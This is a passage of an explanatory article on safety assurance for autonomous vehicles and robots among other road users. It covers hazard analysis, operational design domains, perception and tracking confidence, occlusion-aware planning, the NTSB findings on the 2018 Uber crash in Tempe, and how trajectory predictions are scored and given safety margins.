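# Safety assurance for autonomous systems among other moving agents

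## What safety assurance requires when the surroundings can act

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions without direct human control, such as a driverless car, a delivery robot in an office or a ship with nobody on the bridge. Safety assurance means making such a machine safe and giving people good reason to be confident that it is. Engineers have long done this for aircraft and railways, but it is harder for autonomous systems, partly because many of them move among people and machines that also choose what to do next. These people and machines are called agents, and the machine being assessed is called the ego system.

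Take a driverless car that approaches a junction at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with 30 metres to go. A cyclist on the side road is 15 metres from the same point and rides at 5 metres per second. If neither changes speed, both arrive in three seconds. The cyclist ought to give way, and may or may not do so. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres to stop, so it can hold its speed for two seconds and still stop short. The cyclist, braking half as hard, needs 5 metres and has the same two seconds. (Both figures leave out reaction time.)

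Whether this scene is dangerous depends on what the car and the cyclist do next. If one gives way, nothing happens. If both carry on, they collide. If both brake, the junction jams and a driver behind the car may run into it. Each choice also affects the other. If the car slows early, the cyclist may take that as an invitation to go, and if it holds its speed, the cyclist may stop. To show that the car is safe here, engineers must therefore account for how the cyclist responds to it, which they would not need to do for a fixed hazard such as a bend in the road.

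### Hazards, operating conditions and the safety case

Safety engineers use the word "hazard" more narrowly than everyday speech, where it means anything dangerous. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary from the University of York, defines it as a condition from which an accident can follow "through a sequence of normal events and actions". An accident at the junction can therefore happen without anything breaking, between a car with sound brakes and a cyclist who rides as many cyclists do.

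*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes such hazards as scenarios with three parts: what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings, and the decision it makes. In one example, similar to the junction case, a car approaches a roundabout, a cyclist is on the roundabout to its right, and the car enters. To find such scenarios, an analyst considers each point where the system must choose and works through the combinations of what is really there, what the system takes to be there (its belief state) and what it could do. Some dangerous combinations are easy to overlook. For example, if the car's belief state contains a cyclist who isn't there, the car may stop for no visible reason and the vehicle behind may hit it.

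The analyst uses the belief state to find the scenario but leaves it out of the written hazard, because Hawkins and colleagues regard a false belief as only a possible cause. A car could also detect the cyclist correctly and enter anyway. In their worked examples, though, the cyclist is either there or not there at the moment of decision. The analyst has to add further scenarios for what the cyclist does over the next two seconds, perhaps in response to the car, and the number of those grows quickly.

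Verification means producing evidence that a system meets its stated requirements. The York glossary distinguishes it from validation, which means checking whether those requirements are the right ones. A car can pass every test of a rule for keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead, even if that rule does nothing to prevent a collision with a cyclist coming from the side.

All such evidence holds only for stated conditions. Car makers call these the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the types of road, weather, speeds and times of day for which they designed the system. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, want to extend the idea to other machines, including home robots, where conditions vary in different ways. It is difficult to decide how much detail an ODD needs. Hawkins and colleagues point out that an office robot's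 domain has to specify what the doors are made of, because some sensors cannot detect a translucent one, and that a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for children and adults. An ODD is also less effective at excluding hazards from other agents than hazards from weather, because a developer can keep the cars parked when it snows but cannot keep cyclists who fail to give way off a public street.

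A safety case combines these pieces into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026, and they take a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

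### From situation awareness to action

To choose well at the junction, the car needs situation awareness, and the usual account of this comes from the study of people. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, modelled how human operators make decisions while conditions change. IEEE's overview *Situational Awareness* traces the concept mainly to the investigation of aviation accidents. Endsley's model has three levels of situation awareness. Perception is noticing what is present, comprehension is understanding what it means, and projection is working out what will probably happen next. A driver at the junction perceives a cyclist 15 metres off, understands that the cyclist ought to give way but is looking in the other direction, and expects the cyclist to ride on.

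Endsley named attention and working memory as critical limits on human operators. A computer has different limits, and the second level is difficult for it in different ways. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares two scenes in which a car's sensors find much the same free space ahead. One is a highway with a queue in the right-hand lane, where the car can reasonably use the space. The other is a city street just after lessons have ended, with a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other. Children may step out between the parked vehicles there, and the legal speed may be too fast. To distinguish the scenes, the car has to work out what the bus, the school and the time of day mean together, and even whether the day is a holiday can change the answer.

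*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system's operation as a cycle of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensing produces measurements, such as a barometer's reading of air pressure. Understanding derives more abstract properties from them, such as altitude. The measured and derived properties together form a world model, which gives the system its situation awareness. The system then decides on a course of action and acts. Its action can change the surroundings, which it senses again in the next cycle.

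| Machine step | What it produces | Endsley's level | At the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Measurements | Part of perception | Camera images, laser distances |
| Understand | A world model | The rest of perception, comprehension, much of projection | A cyclist at 15 metres who ought to give way and may not |
| Decide | A course of action | Draws on projection and alters it | Brake now, or hold speed for another second |
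| Act | Visible behaviour | None | The car slows, and the cyclist sees it slow |

The two schemes do not correspond one to one, and projection fits worst. The cyclist's actions depend in part on what the car is about to do, so prediction and planning each require the other. Ullrich and colleagues report that a car tends to drive more aggressively if it predicts others' behavior on the assumption that it will carry out its own plan, and is more reactive if it leaves its plan out of the prediction. Researchers are now trying to let prediction and planning inform each other.

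### Two strategies for keeping the system safe

*Safety assurance strategies for autonomous vehicles* (Wardziński, 2008) distinguishes two ways of assuring the safety of a vehicle that has to react to others. In the first, engineers identify hazardous sequences of events at design time and build barriers that prevent them or reduce their effects. In the second, which Wardziński called dynamic risk assessment, the vehicle assesses the risk of each available action and carries out the safest one. This requires the vehicle to maintain situation awareness and predict how the situation may develop.

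Barriers work very well where somebody controls the surroundings. McDermid and colleagues cite the Docklands Light Railway in London, where physical controls keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls how trains move. Such railways have good safety records. Where nobody controls the surroundings, a barrier is more often a rule that the machine follows. The simplest kind keeps the vehicle out of areas marked as unsafe. At the junction, the rule might be to drop to walking pace whenever anyone on the side road is within 20 metres.

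Outsiders can follow this kind of argument because, for each hazard on the list, a reviewer can find the barrier, look at the tests and question the assumptions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car leave enough room to react if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. Engineers can calculate the distance needed at each speed from the braking performance of both vehicles and the friction of the road, and they must write those assumptions into the safety case. They need to know how hard the driver in front could brake, but not what that driver intends.

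It is still hard to argue that the list is complete. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can specify every scenario on an urban street, and a hazardous scenario that the analysts missed has no barrier. AAIP's *Staying safe in an uncertain world*, a blog post from a research programme at York, gives an example. Volvo had trained its automated driving system to recognise large mammals such as deer and elk and to predict their paths, but when the company began tests in Australia in 2017, the system could not handle the movements of kangaroos. The list can also become outdated, because traffic and streets change after the analysts have finished.

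Barriers can also make a system less useful, because a rule made in advance has to allow for the worst that anyone might do, even though many cyclists would have stopped. A car that crawls past every side road would be safe at the junctions but too slow to be of much use in a city. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, describes the problem as one of keeping autonomous systems safe without limiting speed and comfort so much that people no longer accept them.

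In principle, dynamic risk assessment answers both complaints. A system that estimates risk, meaning the severity of a harm combined with its probability, while operating does not need a separate rule for each sequence of events. It can slow down for a cyclist who is looking the wrong way and keep its speed for one who has already put a foot on the ground. The safety argument can then rest on the general claim that, in any situation, the system compares its options and takes the least dangerous one.

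That claim is hard to support, because the action with the lowest estimated risk is the safest one only if the estimate is roughly right. *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* (2014) describes a trade-off between the completeness of a model and the time available to run it. A car with two seconds to act cannot consider everything the cyclist might do. Wardziński's companion paper, *Dynamic risk assessment in autonomous vehicles motion planning* (2008), addresses the uncertainty of the estimates and the need for vehicles to cooperate. It discusses the method for two simulated scenarios, which are enough to explain how it works but far from enough to show that it would be safe on a road.

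In practice, the two strategies mix. The method of Hawkins and colleagues starts from lists of hazards, as the first strategy does, but because those lists will have gaps, they also ask for systems that can adapt safely to events nobody anticipated. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes combining verification at design time with monitoring during operation and planned updates to the safety argument. The kind of evidence a safety case needs still depends on how much the developer relies on the machine's own judgement.

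### Why the evidence has to come from a world that responds

When safety relies on barriers, people analyse the danger beforehand, and others can check their reasoning on paper. In dynamic risk assessment, the machine assesses the danger anew at every junction, so the safety case must show that the machine's awareness and predictions will be good enough in situations nobody has written down.

McDermid and colleagues divide the task into two analyses, one to find errors in the world model that could lead to a hazardous decision, and one to find decisions that would be undesirable even if the world model were perfect. The division is useful, but neither analysis is easy. Leahy and colleagues write that it is not clear how to verify that a system's internal model of its surroundings is correct. If the model places a cyclist 15 metres away, that estimate can at least be compared with the actual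 distance. A prediction is harder to check. If the car puts the chance that the cyclist will yield at 70 percent and the cyclist rides on, that single outcome is little evidence of whether the estimate was right, and the car's own behaviour may have contributed to it.

Testing the modules separately does not solve this problem. Engineers like to verify each module against its specification so that they can change one without repeating all the work on the rest. Ullrich and colleagues argue that this method is not enough when perception, prediction and planning feed one another. Every value passed between the modules can be permissible while the loop as a whole produces bad driving.

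So engineers have to test the complete system among other agents many times. Public roads are a poor place to begin. Leahy and colleagues note that gathering enough real-world data to check a requirement of, for example, less than one accident per million hours would mean running unverified systems for a long time. On a test track, an engineer can send a dummy across the car's path, but a real cyclist could misjudge the gap and be hurt.

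Recordings of real traffic are safe to test with and plentiful, but the road users in them can't respond to the software being tested. Suppose that in the recording the car slowed and the cyclist rode on. If a new version of the software holds its speed, the recorded cyclist still rides into the car's path, although a real one might have braked. The replay then reports a collision that might never have happened. A replay can also hide a collision. If the recorded cyclist stopped for a fast car, the cyclist stops again when the new software drives more cautiously, although a real one might have ridden out in front of the slower car. A fair test needs a simulation in which the cyclist responds to what the car does.

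Developers can also use mathematical proof, which can cover every case that a model allows, but somebody still has to decide what the cyclist in the model can do. Simulation depends on similar assumptions, and Hawkins and colleagues require developers to justify that their simulation models are valid enough to support the claims they make from them. Simulated agents that respond to the car can also hide errors. If a team builds its simulated cyclists from the same assumptions as its prediction software, the car will do well in simulation even if those assumptions are wrong.

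A weakness at any stage from sensing to deployment therefore undermines the stages after it. The system has to perceive its surroundings and predict what the agents in them will do. Where predictions are too uncertain to rely on, it can partly rely instead on keeping distances that allow for everything an agent could physically do. It must then weigh its options as it moves, with a fallback for when none is good, while other autonomous systems around it do the same. Simulation comes next, where developers must choose scenarios, estimate how often rare accidents would occur, and judge how far the results hold on real streets. Engineers have already completed this whole process for collision avoidance between aircraft. For cars, the results go into a safety case, a regulator or the developer decides on release, and traffic on public roads then tests whether the safety case holds.

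## How a system forms its picture of the present situation

An autonomous system's software has to detect objects from laser returns, radar echoes and camera images, follow them over time and work out what each one is doing. A mistake at one step usually carries into the next. In March 2018, for example, a test car that Uber was running in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents, described the car's software in detail.

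### From sensor readings to tracked objects

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists one lidar on the car's roof, eight radars and ten cameras. A lidar measures the distance to objects by timing the reflections of its laser pulses. The car's lidar covered more than 100 metres in every direction around it. Radar does the same with radio waves, and the car's radar reached 180 metres in a narrow beam. The cameras helped detect vehicles and pedestrians and read traffic lights.

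Detection software groups the readings that seem to come from one object and assigns that object a position. Each detection comes from a single frame, which is one complete set of readings. To estimate how the object moves, the software must match detections of the same object across successive frames and join them into a track.

Tracking software repeatedly predicts where each known object should be, looks for a new detection nearby and corrects its estimate towards the measurement. The correction is larger when the measurement is more reliable relative to the prediction. If the prediction puts a cyclist at 14.5 metres and a noisy sensor measures 14.9, a tracker that gives the measurement a quarter of the weight estimates 14.6. The software starts a new track for any detection that doesn't fit an existing one.

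When a system has just started tracking an object, it can estimate the object's speed only roughly. Suppose a cyclist rides at 5 metres per second, and a sensor measures the cyclist's position ten times a second with an error of up to 0.2 metres. The cyclist moves 0.5 metres between measurements, but the measured movement could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9 metres, which gives a speed between 1 and 9 metres per second. After a full second of tracking, the same errors give a speed between 4.6 and 5.4 metres per second. Software that loses an object's tracking history therefore needs about a second to recover a usable speed from positions alone.

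The next step is to interpret the tracked objects. Uber's software classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and usually assigned it a goal typical of its class. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It generated possible paths for the object from its goal and tracking history.

Information can also flow back from interpretation to perception. Ullrich and colleagues describe recent systems that use an analysis of the whole situation to direct their perception, whereas earlier ones filtered objects by simple rules such as distance. This saves computing time, but a system that has misinterpreted the situation may then direct its perception to the wrong place.

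### How confidence builds from frame to frame

Sensors miss objects and report objects that are not there, so a system has to decide how much to believe a detection. The standard method is Bayesian updating, which starts with a prior probability that the object is there and revises it according to how much more likely the new evidence would be if the object were there than if it were not.

Suppose the prior probability that there is an object at some point ahead is 0.1. The sensor detects real objects 90 percent of the time and raises a false alarm at an empty place 10 percent of the time. Of 1,000 such places, 100 hold an object and produce 90 detections, while the 900 empty ones also produce 90. After one detection the probability is therefore 0.5:

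(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

The second frame starts from 0.5, and another detection raises the probability to 0.9:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

A third detection raises the estimate to about 0.988 and a fourth to about 0.999. A frame without a detection cancels one earlier detection, so two detections followed by a miss return the estimate to 0.5.

A car keeps moving while it waits for more frames. At 20 metres per second and ten frames a second, it covers 2 metres per frame. If it brakes at a probability of 0.5, half of its braking will be unnecessary. If it waits for 0.9, it loses 2 metres of stopping distance, and if it waits for 0.99, it needs four detections and loses 6 metres.

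These figures overstate the certainty because the calculation treats errors in successive frames as independent. A reflection that looks like a car in one frame will probably still look like one a tenth of a second later. Suppose that after one false alarm the chance of another at the same place is 60 percent, and that after one correct detection the chance of another is 95 percent. The second detection then raises the probability that the object is real from 0.5 to only about 0.61. If false alarms and correct detections were both certain to repeat, the second detection would add no information.

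*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from recorded drives. In one, a tracker followed a non-existent object ahead of the car for 39 frames, or 19 seconds. If errors were independent and occurred in 10 percent of frames, the chance of 39 false alarms in a row would be 1 in 10<sup>39</sup>. In the other, a detector failed to find a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. The examples do not show how common such runs are, but they show that it is not safe to assume errors are independent from one frame to the next. A second type of sensor helps more than extra frames from the first, provided that the same conditions do not cause errors in both.

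### Agents the system cannot see

When a parked truck blocks the view, the sensor will detect nothing behind it whether or not somebody is there. The empty reading is therefore not evidence that the space is empty, and the system should keep its prior probability that somebody is there. A system that records only what it detects will treat the hidden space as empty.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions in which the other road user had been hidden behind a vehicle. All three involved cars from Waymo, a driverless taxi company. In San Francisco, one car hit a passenger car that had been behind a bus, and another hit a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck. In Phoenix, a car collided with a left-turning vehicle that had been hidden by a stopped SUV. The injuries were minor, and the human drivers involved also failed to avoid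 the collisions.

The planner keeps a record of every position that a hidden road user could occupy. At each step, it expands this set by the distance a road user could have moved and removes any positions that the sensors now show to be empty. The system therefore gains information over time even when nothing appears. For example, if a side street was empty just before a truck blocked the view, a car can only be in the part of the hidden space that it has had time to reach since then.

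Nyberg and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of a hill crest, where the car's view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. The car wants to travel at 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds. It therefore needs about 25 metres to stop, and must slow to about 11 metres per second to stop within 15. They compared three versions of the planner, with and without a stationary vehicle beyond the crest:

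- The version that considered only visible objects kept its speed and could not stop in time.
- The second version had a safety check for hidden vehicles. After two seconds the check forced emergency braking, whether or not there was anything beyond the crest. With no vehicle there, the car then accelerated hard until the check restricted it again.
- The third version allowed for the shrinking view in its plan. It slowed down early and could stop for the hidden vehicle without emergency intervention.

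The guarantee against collision depends on Nyberg and colleagues' assumptions that the car correctly perceives everything in its line of sight and that hidden road users obey the traffic rules. Their test had only one lane. Pedestrians' possible movements are harder to bound than those of vehicles because pedestrians have no lanes to follow. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists this as a limitation of its own method, a similar planner tested both in simulation and on a real vehicle.

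### Correct beliefs and hazardous actions

An autonomous system can have a perfect picture of its surroundings and still take an unsafe action. Hawkins and colleagues show this in a table that analyses the real state, belief state and action of a robot that may meet an object on its path.

| Object really there? | Object in the belief state? | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
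| Yes | Yes | Continue more slowly | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Change path | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | No | Continue more slowly | Less severe collision |
| Yes | No | Change path to avoid the object | Not possible |
| Yes | No | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| No | No | Continue at the same speed | Safe |

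In the first four rows, the robot's belief is correct, but only one of the four actions is clearly safe. Even stopping can create a hazard, for example if the robot blocks a corridor. The same pattern appears in an example from the same source outside transport, where an insulin pump correctly registers that a patient's blood sugar has risen but keeps the infusion rate unchanged.

The robot table has no row for a false alarm, where an object exists only in the system's belief state. For example, a car may stop for a cyclist who isn't there and be hit by the vehicle behind. Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. These 25 crashes may not have followed false alarms, but sudden braking in traffic can add to the number of such crashes.

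*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tests how well a car drives when its perception is correct. In simulated drives of 16 seconds, two planning programs received the true positions of all objects within the cameras' view. One succeeded in 89.7 percent of the drives and the other in 56.8 percent. Failures included stalling and breaking traffic rules as well as at-fault collisions, so the figures are not accident rates. Better detection alone could not have made the weaker planner reliable.

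An investigator can separate a failure of perception from one of comprehension by asking whether the system would have interpreted the situation correctly if given an accurate list of objects, with their positions, speeds and types. If the car missed a child beside a school bus, perception failed. If it detected the child and the bus but did not recognize that the child might cross, comprehension failed. If it recognized this and still drove on too fast, the fault lay in the decision. The repair depends on which of these failed. For example, a better camera will not help a system that has no way to represent a child running to a bus.

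### The collision in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Uber's test car, a modified Volvo SUV, was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second) under software control, with a human operator in the driver's seat. A woman was crossing the road away from any crosswalk. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, when it was still about 107 metres away. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software then interpreted the sensor data.

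| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
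| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

Each time the software changed the object's classification, it discarded the object's tracking history when predicting a new path. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as something that had just appeared. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software combined that history with the usual goal for the class and predicted that she would travel along the lane. The software did not predict in either case that she would move into the car's path.

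The software never classified her as a pedestrian, which was a failure of perception. It also failed at comprehension, because its designers had not programmed it to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The system could still have used her observed movement to predict that she would cross if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian. Even with the wrong label, it could have predicted this if it had kept her earlier positions, which already showed her moving across the lanes.

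At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. The software now classified the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second to allow time for it to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

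When the one-second period ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. The design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The earlier confusion left the car too little time to stop within its braking limits. Under those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in a little over two seconds at that speed. A correct prediction three seconds before impact would have left enough distance to stop. With 1.2 seconds left, the car could not have reached its full permitted braking before impact, because building up to it took 1.4 seconds.

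The NTSB nevertheless gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds. The investigators expected experimental software to fail and examined the safeguards that should have protected people when it did. They named Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy in similar conditions or slowed significantly before hitting it.

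It was foreseeable that people would cross away from crosswalks. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators routinely met such pedestrians. After the crash, Uber added crossing mid-block to the goals its software could predict for a pedestrian, kept an object's history when its class changed, and removed the one-second delay. It then simulated the crash with newer software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a case its engineers already knew. The result is good evidence that they repaired these faults, but weak evidence that the software could handle other behaviours missing from its list of goals.

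### Recognising the edge of the operational design domain

A system also has to detect whether it is still within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for. Uber's software enforced one part of the ODD by preventing the system from engaging outside routes the company had mapped. The operator had to judge the rest, such as whether the rain was too heavy. Location is comparatively easy to check against a map, but roadworks can make the map wrong, and Waymo vehicles have entered closed construction zones.

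A system has to measure the weather, and the available sensor may not measure exactly what the ODD specifies. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose ODD sets a maximum rain intensity. The car uses the rain sensor of its automatic wipers and treats their switch to fast as a sign that it has reached the boundary. This substitute is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the stated maximum. Hawkins and colleagues also recommend leaving a margin for errors and slow readings. For example, a drone designed for winds below 15 km/h, with gusts up to 20 km/h, might treat a steady wind of 12 km/h as its limit.

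Conditions near the limit can also make the system switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside". One remedy is to keep the status at "outside" for a minimum time after each crossing. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to examine approaches to the boundary and crossings in both directions, and to check whether the system recognises each too early, too late or not at all. Some boundaries have no exact point to test. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow, and meets rain that gradually turns to sleet.

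*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns cameras that help aircraft to land, points out that the limits engineers write for a whole system do not always match the limits of the data used to train its learned components. For instance, an ODD might permit light rain at dusk even though the training images contain hardly any such scenes. The system would then meet every ODD condition while its detector handled images unlike those it was trained on. A system can also monitor its input for unfamiliar data, but developers often use machine learning because they cannot specify the full range of inputs.

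### Scoring errors by their consequences

Developers usually compare detectors by average accuracy, which counts a missed car in a distant lane the same as a missed car directly ahead. Recent research weights each error by the harm it could cause. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel et al., 2025) multiplies two numbers for each object, criticality and severity. Criticality reflects how urgently the car needs to perceive the object, and falls from almost 1 when a collision is one second away to almost 0 at four seconds. Severity reflects the likely injuries. The score for object detection runs from 0 to 1, and the worst error counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one so that many low-stakes successes don't mask it.

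In one scene from Gamerdinger and colleagues, a car approaches a junction and fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. Their safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames. The F1 score, a standard measure that accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the car still detects most of the other objects. The researchers used statistical models of sensors instead of real detectors, so the scene illustrates how the safety score works but does not rank any product.

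Kaul and colleagues express errors in physical units. For a false alarm, they estimate how much speed the car would lose by braking for it, multiplying the average braking by its duration. The false object that persisted for 19 seconds would have slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h. For a missed object, they use the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment. The vehicle missed for 16 seconds would have required braking of only 2.4 metres per second squared, which is moderate, because both vehicles were slowing to a stop. Across two large sets of recorded drives, between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error.

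That range depends on the thresholds, and the method ignores lanes and traffic rules when it decides which objects could collide. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors worth studying, but say the scores cannot replace tests in which the car reacts. The false-alarm score also ignores how closely another vehicle is following, which largely determines whether needless braking leads to a rear-end collision.

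Neither measure covers comprehension. In Tempe, the sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before impact, so a score based only on detection would have counted this as a success.

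## Predicting what other agents will do

In Tempe, the software detected the pedestrian early, but this was of little use because it predicted the pedestrian's path wrongly. Prediction software estimates a trajectory for each tracked object that perception supplies. A trajectory is the object's path and its position at each moment. Other road users' intentions are hidden, so a useful prediction also has to include an estimate of how wrong it may be.

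### From constant velocity to joint prediction

The simplest method assumes that every agent keeps its present speed and direction. It predicts that a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second will be 15 metres further on after three seconds. This often works because most scenes in the common collections of recorded traffic are fairly trivial, with vehicles driving steadily or standing still (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, *Closing the Loop*, 2025). The error grows with time, though. If the measured speed is wrong by 0.4 metres per second, the predicted position is wrong by 1.2 metres after three seconds, even if the cyclist never brakes or turns.

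A system can do better if it can infer where an agent is heading. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, treats a likely destination, such as a food counter in a cafeteria, as if it were a measurement of the person's future position. This narrows the range of possible paths along the whole route. Usually the goal is uncertain too, and the system can weigh several goals by Bayesian updating. Suppose a car puts the chance that a cyclist intends to yield at 70 percent, and half a second passes without any braking. If 30 percent of yielding cyclists and 90 percent of the others would still be riding at full speed by then, the chance falls to 44 percent:

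(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.44

The calculation can only choose among the goals its designers listed, and Uber's list did not include a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

Learned models do not need such a list, because developers train a neural network on recorded traffic. The network takes in a second or so of an agent's movement, the movements of its neighbours and a map. It usually outputs several trajectories, often six, each with a probability and a spread around every position. For the cyclist, one trajectory might stop at the junction with a probability of 0.6, while another crosses it with a probability of 0.3. The network can learn habits that nobody wrote down if they occur often enough in the recordings.

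A model that predicts each agent separately can assign too much probability to combinations that rarely happen. Suppose two cars approach a gap wide enough for one, and each is equally likely to go first or wait. Multiplying the separate predictions gives a 25 percent chance that both drive into the gap and a 25 percent chance that both wait, although in practice one driver nearly always yields to the other. A joint model assigns probabilities to whole outcomes, and might give 49 percent to each car going first and 2 percent to everything else. Ullrich and colleagues report that learned models of this kind are now widely used. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes joint forecasting of trajectories from interactive simulation, where the agents' behaviour develops as they respond to one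 another.

All these methods estimate what agents will probably do, whereas a reachable set contains everything they could do under stated assumptions.

### How researchers score predictions

The usual scores compare a prediction with a recording of what happened. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over all predicted moments. The final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last moment. When a model outputs several trajectories, benchmarks usually score only the best of them. The minADE<sub>6</sub>, for example, is the smallest ADE among six trajectories, and the minFDE<sub>6</sub> is the corresponding final error.

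These scores can look excellent for a model that misses every dangerous manoeuvre. Suppose a model always predicts that a cyclist will ride on for one second and then brake to a stop. Out of 100 cyclists, 98 do exactly that and two ride into the junction. For those two, the errors are as follows:

| Seconds ahead | Predicted distance ridden | Actual distance ridden | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 m | 5 m | 0 m |
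| 2 | 8.75 m | 10 m | 1.25 m |
| 3 | 10 m | 15 m | 5 m |

The predictions for the two cyclists each have an ADE of about 2.1 metres and an FDE of 5 metres. Averaged over all 100 cyclists, the ADE is 4 centimetres and the FDE is 10 centimetres. A rival model that correctly picks out the two cyclists but misplaces everyone by 15 centimetres would rank lower on both measures, even though a car would be much safer using it. Real rankings depend on gaps of this size. Bouzidi and colleagues report that less than 15 centimetres separates the top 100 entries on the leaderboard of Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic, and that 8 centimetres separates the top 20 on Waymo's.

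A best-of-six score can be perfect even when the model gave the actual outcome a very low probability. Suppose a model assigns a combined probability of 99 percent to five trajectories in which a cyclist brakes, and 1 percent to a sixth in which the cyclist rides on. If the cyclist follows the sixth trajectory exactly, the minADE<sub>6</sub> is zero, but a planner that relies on the most probable trajectory would still expect the cyclist to stop.

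*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports collision rates and position errors at half-second intervals up to six seconds ahead, which shows when predictions begin to drift.

Learned models are clearly more accurate than extrapolation on these measures. Bouzidi and colleagues trained three such models on four traffic datasets and predicted six seconds ahead. On scenes like those in the training data, the models' minADE<sub>6</sub> was between 0.50 and 0.60 metres, compared with 3.89 metres for constant velocity. Their errors rose to between 0.87 and 1.07 metres on 50 scenes selected because the car and another road user had to interact to avoid reaching the same point at nearly the same time, which is when accurate prediction matters most.

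### Turning past errors into a safety margin

A planner needs an estimate of how much room to leave around a predicted position. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that calculates this margin from past prediction errors, and it works with any prediction model. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) applied it to robots and cars moving among pedestrians.

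Suppose a developer has 99 recorded cases that played no part in training and accepts a miss rate of 5 percent. For each case, the developer measures the distance between the predicted and actual positions three seconds ahead, and then sorts the 99 distances. The safety radius is the 95th smallest. If the next case resembles the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls within the first 95 is at least 95 percent. In general, with *k* recorded errors and a permitted miss rate δ, the radius is the error with this rank, rounded up:

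(*k* + 1) × (1 − δ)

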